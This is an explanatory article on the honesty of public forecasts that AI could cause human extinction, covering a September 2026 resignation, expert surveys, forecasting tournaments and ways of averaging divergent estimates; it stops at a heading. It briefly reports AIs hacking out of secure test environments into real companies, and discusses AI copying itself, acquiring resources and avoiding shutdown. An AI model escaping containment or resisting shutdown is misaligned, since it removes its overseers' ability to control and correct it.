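# Honesty about uncertainty and expert disagreement in grim AI forecasts

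## What does a grim AI forecast claim?

A grim AI forecast is a public statement that artificial intelligence may or will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Some include a date or a probability, but many don't. AI researchers have made such forecasts for years, mostly to one another. In the second week of September 2026, the forecasts reached an audience of millions, and most of the difficulties in stating one honestly appeared within about three days.

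On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. He had spent three years there and at its rival OpenAI working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote on the social network X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted that line the next morning.

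Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied the same evening that Coxon was correct. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," Hubinger wrote. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. That night his colleague Samuel Marks, writing in a personal capacity, warned of "extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" that could come in the next few years. Coxon's post soon passed 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

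More agreement followed from Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI. He joined the board of its nonprofit on the Wednesday and published his own estimate of the risk. Others rejected the warnings. When reporters asked President Trump on Thursday whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction, he answered "No, I don't have any", according to the Bloomberg report in Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026). Within days he called such fears a hoax, according to the headline of Geo News' *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'* (2026). The science writer Philip Ball also dismissed the warnings, arguing in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators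 on AI. The computer scientist Cal Newport disputed the premise of the warnings, as the title of his *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* shows.

### The parts of a forecast

Hubinger's ten-word sentence, like any forecast of its kind, has a speaker, an event, a time period and a probability, and it depends on conditions he didn't state. Between them, people who repeated it got nearly all of these wrong.

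The forecast is Hubinger's alone. He wrote that "we" believe AI could kill all humans, but gave the number as his own. The summary line of The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher's Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* nonetheless says he warned that his company believes AI could kill everyone within a decade. Open Magazine's *'AI could kill us all'* was more careful and described the figure as personal. The distinction matters because the company was weeks away from selling shares to the public. Its lawyers would presumably have reviewed an official estimate, and readers could have held the company to it.

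The forecast period runs to September 2036. Coxon's "end of the decade" falls around 2030, and his sentence includes no probability. *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036* (Leong, 2026) combines the two statements, so Coxon, who resigned, appears to have made the forecast of the man who stayed.

Periods matter more than they seem to, because a probability without one has no definite meaning. In his statement Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. Set beside Hubinger's 10%, the 15% looks like a near neighbour. Spread evenly, though, 10% over ten years is about 1% a year, while 15% over three years is a little over 5% a year. Christiano's two figures also imply that he expects the danger to grow: if the first year carries 4%, each of the next two must carry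 about 6% for the total to reach 15%. (Hubinger's number is a floor, so his true figure may be well above 1% a year.)

Readers can easily overlook that "more than 10%" is only a minimum. Someone who believes the probability is 11% and someone who believes it is 70% could both give that answer.

A forecast can be unconditional, taking every possible course of events into account, or conditional, about what happens if something else happens first. Hubinger didn't say which kind his figure is. The natural reading is that it is unconditional, and so allows for governments stepping in, companies slowing down, or superintelligence failing to arrive by 2036. Christiano made clear that his percentages are unconditional by calling them "all-things-considered". Elsewhere in the same statement he made a conditional forecast. If people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", he expects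 that they will permanently lose control of it. This sounds far grimmer than 15%, but the two claims are consistent, since he may think that people will delay building such a system or will align it better.

### "Could" and "will"

The claim that AI could kill everyone states a possibility, and it is true whether the chance is one in a million or 90%. A probability, such as a 10% chance that AI kills everyone, is a more specific claim. The Tom's Hardware headline *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* combines the two.

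The claim that there is a 10% chance AI "could" kill everyone has two readings. On the first, "could" adds nothing and the chance of extinction is 10%. On the second, there is a 10% chance that AI becomes able to kill everyone, and some further chance that it does. If that further chance were one in five, the chance of extinction would be 0.10 × 0.20, or 2%. Readers can't tell from the wording which is meant. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* dropped the "could", which almost certainly matches what Hubinger meant. But his own post was ambiguous, because the "it" in his sentence refers back to a sentence containing "could".

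The same thing happened to Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind. In late September, Reuters reported that he believed there was at least a 10% chance that AI "could lead to human ...", in a story The Jerusalem Post carried as *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Of this, the story puts only his description of the chance, "ridiculously high", in quotation marks, so "could" may be the reporter's word.

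News reports can also understate a forecast. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, wrote that researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity in the next decade. The phrase is accurate, but it would also describe a one-in-a-billion chance. It omits the size of the estimated risk, which was the only thing that made Hubinger's post news.

### Which catastrophe?

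Extinction means nobody is left. Loss of control means people can no longer correct AI systems or shut them down. It might lead to extinction, or it might leave billions of people alive with no say over their future. Less severe catastrophes, from which humanity would recover, include a pandemic that AI helped a terrorist engineer and a cyberattack that cuts off power and water across a continent.

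Christiano distinguished loss of control from extinction. His percentages were for "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", after which he wrote that "most people could die". If nine people in ten died, some 800 million would remain. Yet Semafor reported his statement under a headline about extinction, in Chivers (2026), *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. Christiano certainly supported Coxon's alarm, but he gave no probability of extinction.

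The insider shorthand P(doom) makes this worse. It usually means a person's own probability that AI causes extinction or permanent human disempowerment. But as Scribner points out, some speakers mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Newspapers list the figures side by side anyway. Here are some that circulated in September 2026, with the missing parts of each forecast restored.

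| Speaker | Event | Period | Probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon | AI "could kill us all" | By the end of the decade | None given | Axios |
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Next decade | More than 10% | Axios |
| Paul Christiano | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | One year; three years | 4%; 15% | Christiano |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate and AI pioneer | AI causes human extinction | None reported | 10–20% | Axios |
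| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | Things go "really, really badly" | None reported | 25% | Axios |

Amodei's number is the highest in the table, but he could easily be the least worried person in it about extinction. His 25% is for things going very badly, which includes extinction and other outcomes. A broad event is always at least as likely as any narrower event it includes, so his probability of extinction could be 20%, or 1%.

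### What the number means

These probabilities are degrees of belief. They measure how strongly a person expects something, on a scale from 0 (certain it won't happen) to 1 (certain it will). Nobody can calculate them from past cases, as an insurer does with house fires, because AI has never caused an extinction.

Betting odds give a probability a definite meaning. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, a post on a widely read blog, gave a 25% chance that AGI would arrive by 2027. A commenter replied that anyone who believes this should accept a bet at three to one, losing $1,000 if AGI fails to appear by then and gaining $3,000 if it does. At exactly 25%, the bet breaks even, because a quarter of $3,000 and three quarters of $1,000 are both $750. Such a bet works poorly for extinction, because the winner couldn't collect, but the probability has the same meaning. A person who sincerely gives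 extinction a 10% chance expects it about as strongly as drawing the one black ball from a bag of ten.

Some forecasters warn that their own numbers are rough. Hinton, who gave 10–20%, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Christiano described his numbers as subjective beliefs that convey roughly how big he thinks the problem is, and said he has no model that yields precise or stable estimates. Axios noted that inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while people outside hear it as they would if Boeing's head of safety gave those odds for the next generation of aircraft. A 10% estimate that comes from ignorance is less reliable than one based on crash records, and new evidence should change it more, but until that evidence arrives, the public is right to find it just as alarming.

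### AGI, superintelligence and timelines

Most extinction forecasts depend on another forecast, which researchers call a timeline, of when AI will reach some level of ability. The usual milestones are artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches people at most intellectual work, and later superintelligence.

Definitions of AGI vary. OpenAI's definition, which a former employee read to the US Senate in Saunders (2024), *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which seems to include plumbing and nursing. The Astral Codex Ten forecast requires only AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in January 2025 that he saw a 50% chance of AGI within three years, according to *AI Industry Leaders*, a collection of quotations by the campaign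 group ControlAI. According to a Fox Business headline, Nvidia's chief executive has declared that AGI has already arrived. These people may disagree about the future, or only about what AGI means. Definitions of superintelligence vary too. Fortune (2024) described it as more capable than all humans combined, a much higher bar than outperforming the best individual in each field.

*My AI Opinions* treats the gap between the two milestones as a separate forecast. On its account, the gap could be short if AI improves AI, but long if computing power is scarce or if training data make human level easier to reach than to pass.

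The chance that AI causes human extinction by a given date depends partly on how soon sufficiently powerful AI is built. Suppose that only a superintelligence could kill everyone. Then the chance of extinction by 2036 is the chance that somebody builds one in time, multiplied by the chance that it kills everyone by then if they do. One forecaster may reach 10% from a 50% chance that superintelligence is built and a 20% chance that it then kills everyone. Another may reach 10% from chances of 20% and 50%. Despite giving the same total, they disagree about how soon superintelligence is likely to arrive and how dangerous it would be, both of which a government would want to know.

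### Three things to be honest about

People who make public forecasts convey something about their own beliefs, the strength of the evidence, and the views of other experts. They can be truthful about their beliefs and still mislead people about the evidence or what other experts think, as Coxon's sentence about the people building AI shows.

He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and so had nothing to gain from "juicing up" the company's valuation. That counts heavily against the charge that his warning was marketing, but it has no bearing on whether he was right.

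His sentence gives no evidence, and its force comes entirely from who holds the belief. Listeners will naturally assume that insiders have seen something. Axios reasoned this way, calling the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise" and then arguing that it would be reckless to ignore people who work with unreleased models. That is a fair reason to pay attention, but it doesn't show whether the builders' fear is based on experiments, theory or each other's opinions. Marks gave readers more evidence, citing a case in which AIs from several developers, without being asked, hacked their way out of secure test environments and into real companies. Outsiders can investigate that case and can also see how far such an incident is from extinction.

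Coxon's phrase "the people building AI" sounds like it means all of them. He was well placed to report on his colleagues at two companies, but the field is bigger than that. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, wrote *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* with Richards and other colleagues, an essay against the focus on extinction. Scribner reports that Yann LeCun, who founded the company AMI Labs, considers AI doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Someone who heard only Coxon's sentence would not know that some people building AI hold these views.

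Coxon also made the opposite accusation, that many executives and senior researchers choose their words for the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If he is right, some of the calmer public statements describe the evidence and the spread of expert opinion accurately but misrepresent the speaker's own view.

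## How far apart are the experts, and why?

Surveys are a better guide to what the people building AI believe than Coxon's sentence is. Many AI researchers take the risk of extinction seriously, but they disagree enormously about how big it is.

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has asked AI researchers nearly identical questions four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Other researchers still use the 2023 answers as their benchmark. In October of that year, the group emailed everyone it could find who had published at any of five leading AI conferences or in a leading AI journal. It counted 18,459 working email addresses and 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%.

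The median answer to the most general question about extinction was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very large numbers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of the 1,321 answers ran from 0% to 70%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

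Hubinger's forecast is a good deal grimmer than a common answer among AI researchers three years earlier. The percentages are similar, but his "more than 10%" covers only ten years, while the researchers were answering for the next hundred years or for all time.

### What AI Impacts asked

The 5% comes from a few similar questions, whose wording is in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The general version asked how likely it was that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another version added a limit of 100 years, and another covered only catastrophes that result from people's inability to control advanced AI. Each researcher saw one version, chosen at random. Everyone also got a separate question about the long-run effects of very capable AI, whose options included "extremely bad" outcomes, such as extinction.

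The median was 5% on every question except the one about loss of control, where it was 10%. One person could not consistently give both answers, since losing control of AI is only one of the ways it could cause a catastrophe. The same inconsistency appeared in the previous survey, and AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* suggests that chance could explain it. Different people answered the two questions, and the median respondent was close to the divide between 5% and 10%, so the median could easily have been either number. A rise from 5% to 10% between two such surveys might therefore not reflect any change in opinion.

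The 5% covers both extinction and permanent disempowerment, and AI Impacts concedes that nobody knows how much of it respondents meant for each. Some researchers described disasters other than extinction in their written comments, which is some evidence that the extinction share is low.

The format of the answer may matter even more than the wording. In an experiment that AI Impacts discusses, forecasting researchers showed people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then asked for the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than usual. Such a drop would turn 5% into about one in 20 million.

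AI Impacts doubts that its own respondents were confused in this way. Someone whose real guess is one in a million would probably type 0 or 1, not 5. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject also gave numbers similar to or slightly higher than those of researchers who hadn't. If the 5% were careless, more thought would probably have lowered it. These are good reasons to think the researchers meant roughly what they wrote. But if a comparison with lightning can move anyone's answer that far, some people's numbers depend more on how the question is asked than on a settled belief.

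### The 85% who didn't reply

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey questions and declined to answer them. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them took the perspective of an "AI-doomer". He also objected that some required respondents to assume that people will eventually build a machine able to outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts.

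He is right about those questions. They produce conditional forecasts, and a researcher who thinks such a machine is impossible cannot say so. But the three versions of the extinction question contain no such assumption, and their medians were just as high.

The bigger concern is that many researchers who share Dietterich's view skipped the survey, leaving the worried ones to answer. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by paying respondents and by describing the topic in its invitation only as the future of AI progress. About 15% of those who opened the survey left without answering anything, but 95% of those who started it finished. AI Impacts also found that the median was still 5% among researchers who had given "little" or "very little" thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines.

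That is strong evidence that committed worriers didn't produce the result. It also makes the 5% harder to describe as expert knowledge, because people who barely remembered considering the question gave the same typical answer as everyone else.

The survey also supports a cruder claim that needs no assumption about the people who didn't reply. Roughly half the respondents, about 1,300 published AI researchers, put the risk at 5% or more. Even if everyone who didn't reply thought the risk was zero, these 1,300 would be about 7% of the people the group reached. That would be a small minority, but enough to refute the idea that nobody who works on AI is worried.

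A larger survey seems to point the other way. University College London's Centre for Responsible Innovation asked over 4,000 researchers in more than 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers that the survey "suggests not". AI Impacts, which runs the other survey, objects that the response rate was only 4%. The difference between the two surveys' questions seems more important. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance might well worry most about misinformation, because it is already happening, so both surveys can be right.

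Surveys about policy also cause confusion. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. This shows widespread unease, but it can't be converted into a probability. Someone who puts the risk at 1% may think that is reason enough to slow down, while someone who puts it at 20% may oppose a slowdown because they expect less careful competitors to carry on.

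### Different groups, different numbers

In February 2026, before a summit on existential security, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields estimated the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25%, and their mean was 34%. The figures cover only those who agreed to share their answers publicly.

Estimates were higher still among the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard. Before the event, the organisers asked an adapted version of AI Impacts' general question, and the median answer was in the 40% to 60% range. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap partly to who chose to come and partly to changes in the question, which included the word "unimpeded". AI had also advanced a great deal in the two years between the surveys.

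Superforecasters, generalists with top forecasting records, give much lower numbers than AI specialists. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters and specialists forecast threats to humanity. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median AI specialist gave it 3%.

| Who answered | When | Event | Median |
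|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists in the same tournament | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no time limit | 5% |
| AI safety leaders | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
| Harvard event audience | Published 2026 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | About 50% |

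The estimates in the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about 130. Some of that gap is because they cover different events, but most of it is probably because different people made them, so anyone who wants a particular number can get it by choosing whom to call an expert.

There is no neutral way to choose which experts to trust. Nobody has seen AI cause human extinction, so nobody can be an expert on it in the way that engineers, who have many collapsed bridges to study, are experts on why bridges collapse. AI researchers know how the systems work, but the outcome also depends on how governments would react and how hard it is to kill eight billion people, and the researchers have no special knowledge of either. AI safety specialists have studied the arguments most closely, but people who find those arguments weak are unlikely to make a career of them, so the specialists' high estimates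 partly reflect who joined the field. Superforecasters have proved their skill, mostly on questions about world events that were settled within a few years. That skill may not carry over to forecasts for 2100, and they have underestimated AI's progress in mathematics.

National security officials know more than any of these groups about how states behave in a race. According to *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, 61% of national security professionals surveyed in 2026 put the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. Many also said they had revised their predictions within the past few months, so such a survey can quickly go out of date.

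AI systems' forecasts vary far less than people's do. Kauk put AI Impacts' general question to 241 language models in November 2026. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. About 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, researchers or other experts. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments and probably repeat what people have written, including published polls. Anyone who asks a chatbot how dangerous AI is may therefore wrongly conclude that human experts agree.

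### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether the two sides disagree because they have not listened to each other. It ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Of the 22 participants, eleven were concerned about AI and were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and others in the effective altruism movement. The other eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters.

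For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They had to forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse humanity would never recover from.

By the end of the project, the concerned group's median had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median was still about 170 times the sceptics'. Many participants also said that the arguments they heard during the project weren't what changed their forecasts.

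The organisers found moderate evidence against the idea that the two groups had failed to engage or had misunderstood each other. They also asked participants to look for "cruxes", events observable by 2030 that would bring the two sides closer together. One of the best candidates was whether independent testers would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The organisers calculated that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical concerned participant and a typical sceptic, as most of their disagreement was not about the next few years.

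The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. Both thought that AI able to outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work would very likely exist by 2100, with a median estimate of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned group. When the organisers asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or in human well-being, the concerned group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%.

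On the question with the longer time horizon, the gap between the groups shrank from 170 to one to four to three. This is partly because they disagreed about timing. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group gave a median of 2045 and the sceptics gave 2450. But the longer question also counted milder disasters, so the sceptics were often expecting something less bad than extinction. The collaboration included only 22 hand-picked people, so neither group's numbers should be taken as typical of its side. It is more useful for showing that people can agree that AI poses a serious long-run danger and still give very different answers to the question that reporters usually ask.

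### Where the disagreement comes from

Much of the disagreement is about cause and effect. The participants differed over how soon AI would far surpass people at everything, how often such systems would develop goals that lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Some sceptics argued that an AI would need great physical abilities as well as mental ones, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people.

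Differences of this kind multiply. If extinction requires four things to go wrong, one after another, a forecaster who gives each a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, arrives at 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%, while one who gives each a 20% chance arrives at 0.16%. These numbers are invented, but the gap is almost the same as the one between the two groups, and neither forecaster holds a bizarre opinion about any single step.

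The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* found the same sort of disagreement in a later set of forecasts. Experts' forecasts implied that a deadly global catastrophe caused by AI is about five times as likely if AI progresses rapidly as if it progresses slowly. Both optimists and pessimists thought rapid progress was dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would grow large enough to kill a tenth of the world's population, the threshold in the question. Some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting first, which is a political question that nobody can settle by examining an AI system.

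Experts may also disagree because some know more about AI safety than others. In a survey of 111 AI experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as keeping themselves running, even if their final goals are very different. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas.

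Ignorance of the arguments may explain why some researchers are calm, but it can't explain why all of them are. The survey doesn't show that sceptics would worry if they read more, because people who think a danger is imaginary have little reason to study it. The adversarial collaboration is evidence against that idea. The sceptics there spent weeks with the arguments, and their median estimate rose by two hundredths of a percentage point.

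The remaining difference is in how far people trust theoretical arguments. The concerned participants were more willing to rely on arguments with several steps of logic. The sceptics doubted that such arguments help much in predicting the future, and they started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the precedent that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the end of less intelligent ones. Both sides are reasoning from something true about the past, but they disagree about which part of it AI resembles, which is why more facts about current AI models changed their views so little.

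Where people work seems to matter as well. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. University researchers were more sceptical than those at the leading companies that it would lead to explosive growth. Company researchers may know more because they see systems before the public does. But people who expect explosive growth may also be more likely to join those companies, and 25 interviews aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

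### What the disagreement itself shows

Some people treat the spread of opinion as a warning in itself. If engineers disagreed by a factor of a hundred about the chance that a new bridge would collapse, nobody would drive across it. In a mature science, specialists can calculate such risks and check one another's work. On this view, AI researchers' inability to do so shows that they don't understand what they are building, which is dangerous whoever turns out to be right.

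The argument is only half convincing. Disagreement does show that the science is immature, but plenty of immature sciences are harmless. Nutritionists have argued for decades about which diet is best, and their disagreement doesn't make food more dangerous. The bridge is frightening because everybody already knows that a falling bridge kills people. To find the disagreement about AI frightening, one also has to believe that AI could become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and the experts disagree about that too. The argument should be more convincing to someone who shares the collaboration sceptics' view that very powerful AI is likely this century.

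Other people conclude that the forecasts contain no knowledge to report, because surveying 2,778 experts can't create a sound technical basis for a forecast if none of them has one. AI Impacts accepts much of this argument. It says that experts' answers are often inconsistent and vary so widely that the average individual forecast must be fairly inaccurate. It still defends publishing them, because people used to assume that nobody working on AI was worried, and that would have been a good reason to feel reassured if it were true. It also points out that governments have to guess how dangerous AI is whether they regulate it or leave it alone.

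If experts know nothing about the chance of extinction, then 0.12% is no better supported than 20%. An unknown risk isn't necessarily negligible, though people who say that nothing is known often treat it that way. The sceptics in the collaboration based their low estimate on the view that the world seldom changes fast, not on ignorance, so anyone who relies on that estimate has to defend that view.

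## How can a wide spread of views be reported fairly?

A reporter with room for only one number will usually choose an average, which works when most experts give similar answers. But in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, the experts formed two camps, and neither camp would accept an average of the two as a forecast.

### Two groups, one number

The concerned participants finished with a median of 20%, and the sceptics with 0.12%. The groups were the same size, so if everyone had given their group's median, the mean across all participants would be 10.06%.

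Some forecasters prefer to average the odds using the geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. They are 0.20 ÷ 0.80, or 0.25, for the concerned group and 0.0012 ÷ 0.9988, or about 0.0012, for the sceptics. The geometric mean is √(0.25 × 0.0012), or about 0.0173, which converts to a probability of 0.0173 ÷ 1.0173, or about 1.7%.

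One reporter could therefore write that experts see a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe and another that they see about a one-in-sixty chance, and both would have done the arithmetic correctly.

The ordinary average suits someone who thinks one of the groups is right but has no idea which. If the risk is equally likely to be 20% or 0.12%, the overall risk is 10.06%.

The geometric mean suits forecasters who have seen much the same evidence and whose numbers are all rough readings of it. People who misjudge small probabilities tend to be wrong by some multiple, and under this method one person's tenfold overestimate cancels another's tenfold underestimate. If a discovery doubles everyone's odds, it also doubles the combined odds, so the forecasters can update before or after combining their answers and get the same result. The ordinary average lacks this property. Statisticians call the general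 method logarithmic pooling, and *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) suggests it for experts who have read the same articles and reached different conclusions.

Each method has a weakness. The ordinary average barely changes with how sceptical the sceptics are. If they had said one in a million, it would have fallen only from 10.06% to 10.00%, while the geometric mean would have fallen to 0.05%. A single answer of zero would have made the geometric mean zero. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), 25% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 0%, so a geometric mean of everyone's odds would imply that the field sees no risk.

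Both results also depend on who was invited. If three quarters of the participants had been concerned, the ordinary average would have been 15%, and if only one quarter had been, it would have been 5%. The median is even more sensitive, because one more concerned participant would move it to 20% and one more on the other side would move it to 0.12%.

Medians can also form a set of answers that no respondent could have given. Researchers in the 2022 survey had to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The five medians were 10%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%, which add up to only 60%.

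### What to report instead

A fair summary gives the range of answers and shows where they cluster. It also tells readers whom the researchers asked, what the question was, and why people on each side answered as they did. This takes less space than it sounds. For the collaboration, it could read:

In 2023, researchers recruited eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics, most of them top generalist forecasters. They asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a collapse that humanity never recovers from by 2100. After eight weeks of argument, the typical answer was 20% among the worried and 0.12% among the sceptics. The worried group pointed out that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones. The sceptics replied that the world usually changes slowly and that long theoretical arguments are a poor guide to the future.

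When the answers to a large survey don't form two neat camps, it helps to report how many people answered above or below certain levels. In 2022, for example, a quarter of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome no chance, while 48% gave it at least 10%. Reporting these shares also prevents a common misreading of the median. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* points out that a median of 5% means the researcher in the middle gives disaster a 5% chance, not that 5% of researchers expect disaster.

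Readers also need to know which of a speaker's claims rest on expertise or first-hand knowledge. Two days after Coxon resigned, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI companies, argued in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that the media too rarely make this distinction. He accepted that Coxon could testify to what people at OpenAI and Anthropic were thinking, but argued that some of Coxon's other claims were speculative or outside his expertise. Marcus's complaint is fair, and it applies to sceptics too. For example, a cybersecurity specialist who dismisses the risk of extinction may know little about pandemics.

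### "Half of AI researchers"

In 2023, many people repeated a claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Tristan Harris, a campaigner on the harms of technology, used it in a popular talk, and the physicist Max Tegmark cited it in Time. People often added the question of whether you would board a plane if half the engineers who built it gave it a 10% chance of crashing.

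The claim comes from AI Impacts' 2022 survey. The group contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published at either of two machine-learning conferences in 2021, and 738 replied. Harris and Tegmark were citing the version of the survey's extinction question that covers only a loss of control over AI. Sundin reports in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* that 162 people answered this version, and 81 of them, exactly half, put the risk at 10% or more.

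So "half" was accurate, but much of the rest was not. The researchers were asked about extinction or disempowerment, but Harris and Tegmark mentioned only extinction. They also used the more alarming of two similar questions. The median of the 149 answers to the general version was 5%. And 162 people is a small sample of a whole field. Even if they were a random sample of AI researchers, chance could easily shift the result by eight percentage points either way. The historian Yuval Noah Harari wrote in The New York Times that over 700 top academics had answered the question, but that was roughly the number who had answered any part of the survey.

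Sundin's correction also contains a mistake. He calculates a 4% response rate for the question by dividing 162 by 4,271, but most respondents never saw that version because the survey assigned versions at random. In the 2023 survey, which worked the same way, AI Impacts found that on average 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. The relevant response rate is the survey's 17%, which is still low enough to worry about.

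The original claim was also closer to the truth than the correction suggests. Sundin says 559 people answered a different question, which asked them to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. On that assumption, 48% gave at least a 10% chance that the long-run result would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". An accurate version would have been longer but almost as alarming: nearly half of the machine-learning researchers who answered a 2022 survey gave at least a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

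Sundin also shows how easily someone could have picked the opposite result. On the same question, 20% of respondents put the chance of an extremely good outcome at 50% or more, while only 9% put the chance of an extremely bad one that high. His mock headline about a 50% chance that AI leads to paradise is about as faithful to the survey as what Harris told his audiences.

### False balance and false consensus

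False balance means presenting two sides as equally supported when the evidence or expert opinion is lopsided. For years, reporters covering climate change paired a climate scientist with someone who denied that humans were warming the planet, and audiences could easily conclude that scientists were evenly split. False consensus is the opposite error: presenting one side of a real dispute as the view of the whole field.

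The second error was easy to find in September 2026. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) promised nine AI experts warning that AI could kill everyone very soon. All nine may have been worth hearing, but a list of people who agree can't show how many others disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute easily found eleven sceptics for a single project.

False balance is harder to spot, because it depends on the question. In 2022, three quarters of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome some chance, so a debate between one expert who sees a risk and one who sees none would overstate how many see none. Only 9% put the chance at 50% or more, so a debate about whether AI will probably end in disaster would overstate how many think it will. Respondents were split almost evenly on whether the chance is above or below 10%, so a debate with one expert on each side of that question would be fair.

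Broadcasters like to book the most extreme guests. They might pair Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with LeCun, who thinks it is practically zero. Many more researchers share LeCun's estimate than Yampolskiy's. A quarter of the 2022 respondents answered 0%, whereas only about one in twenty respondents to the 2023 survey's general question about extinction gave 70% or more. The pairing also leaves out the large group in between, who think the risk is small but still worth worrying about.

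### Two reports on the same alarm

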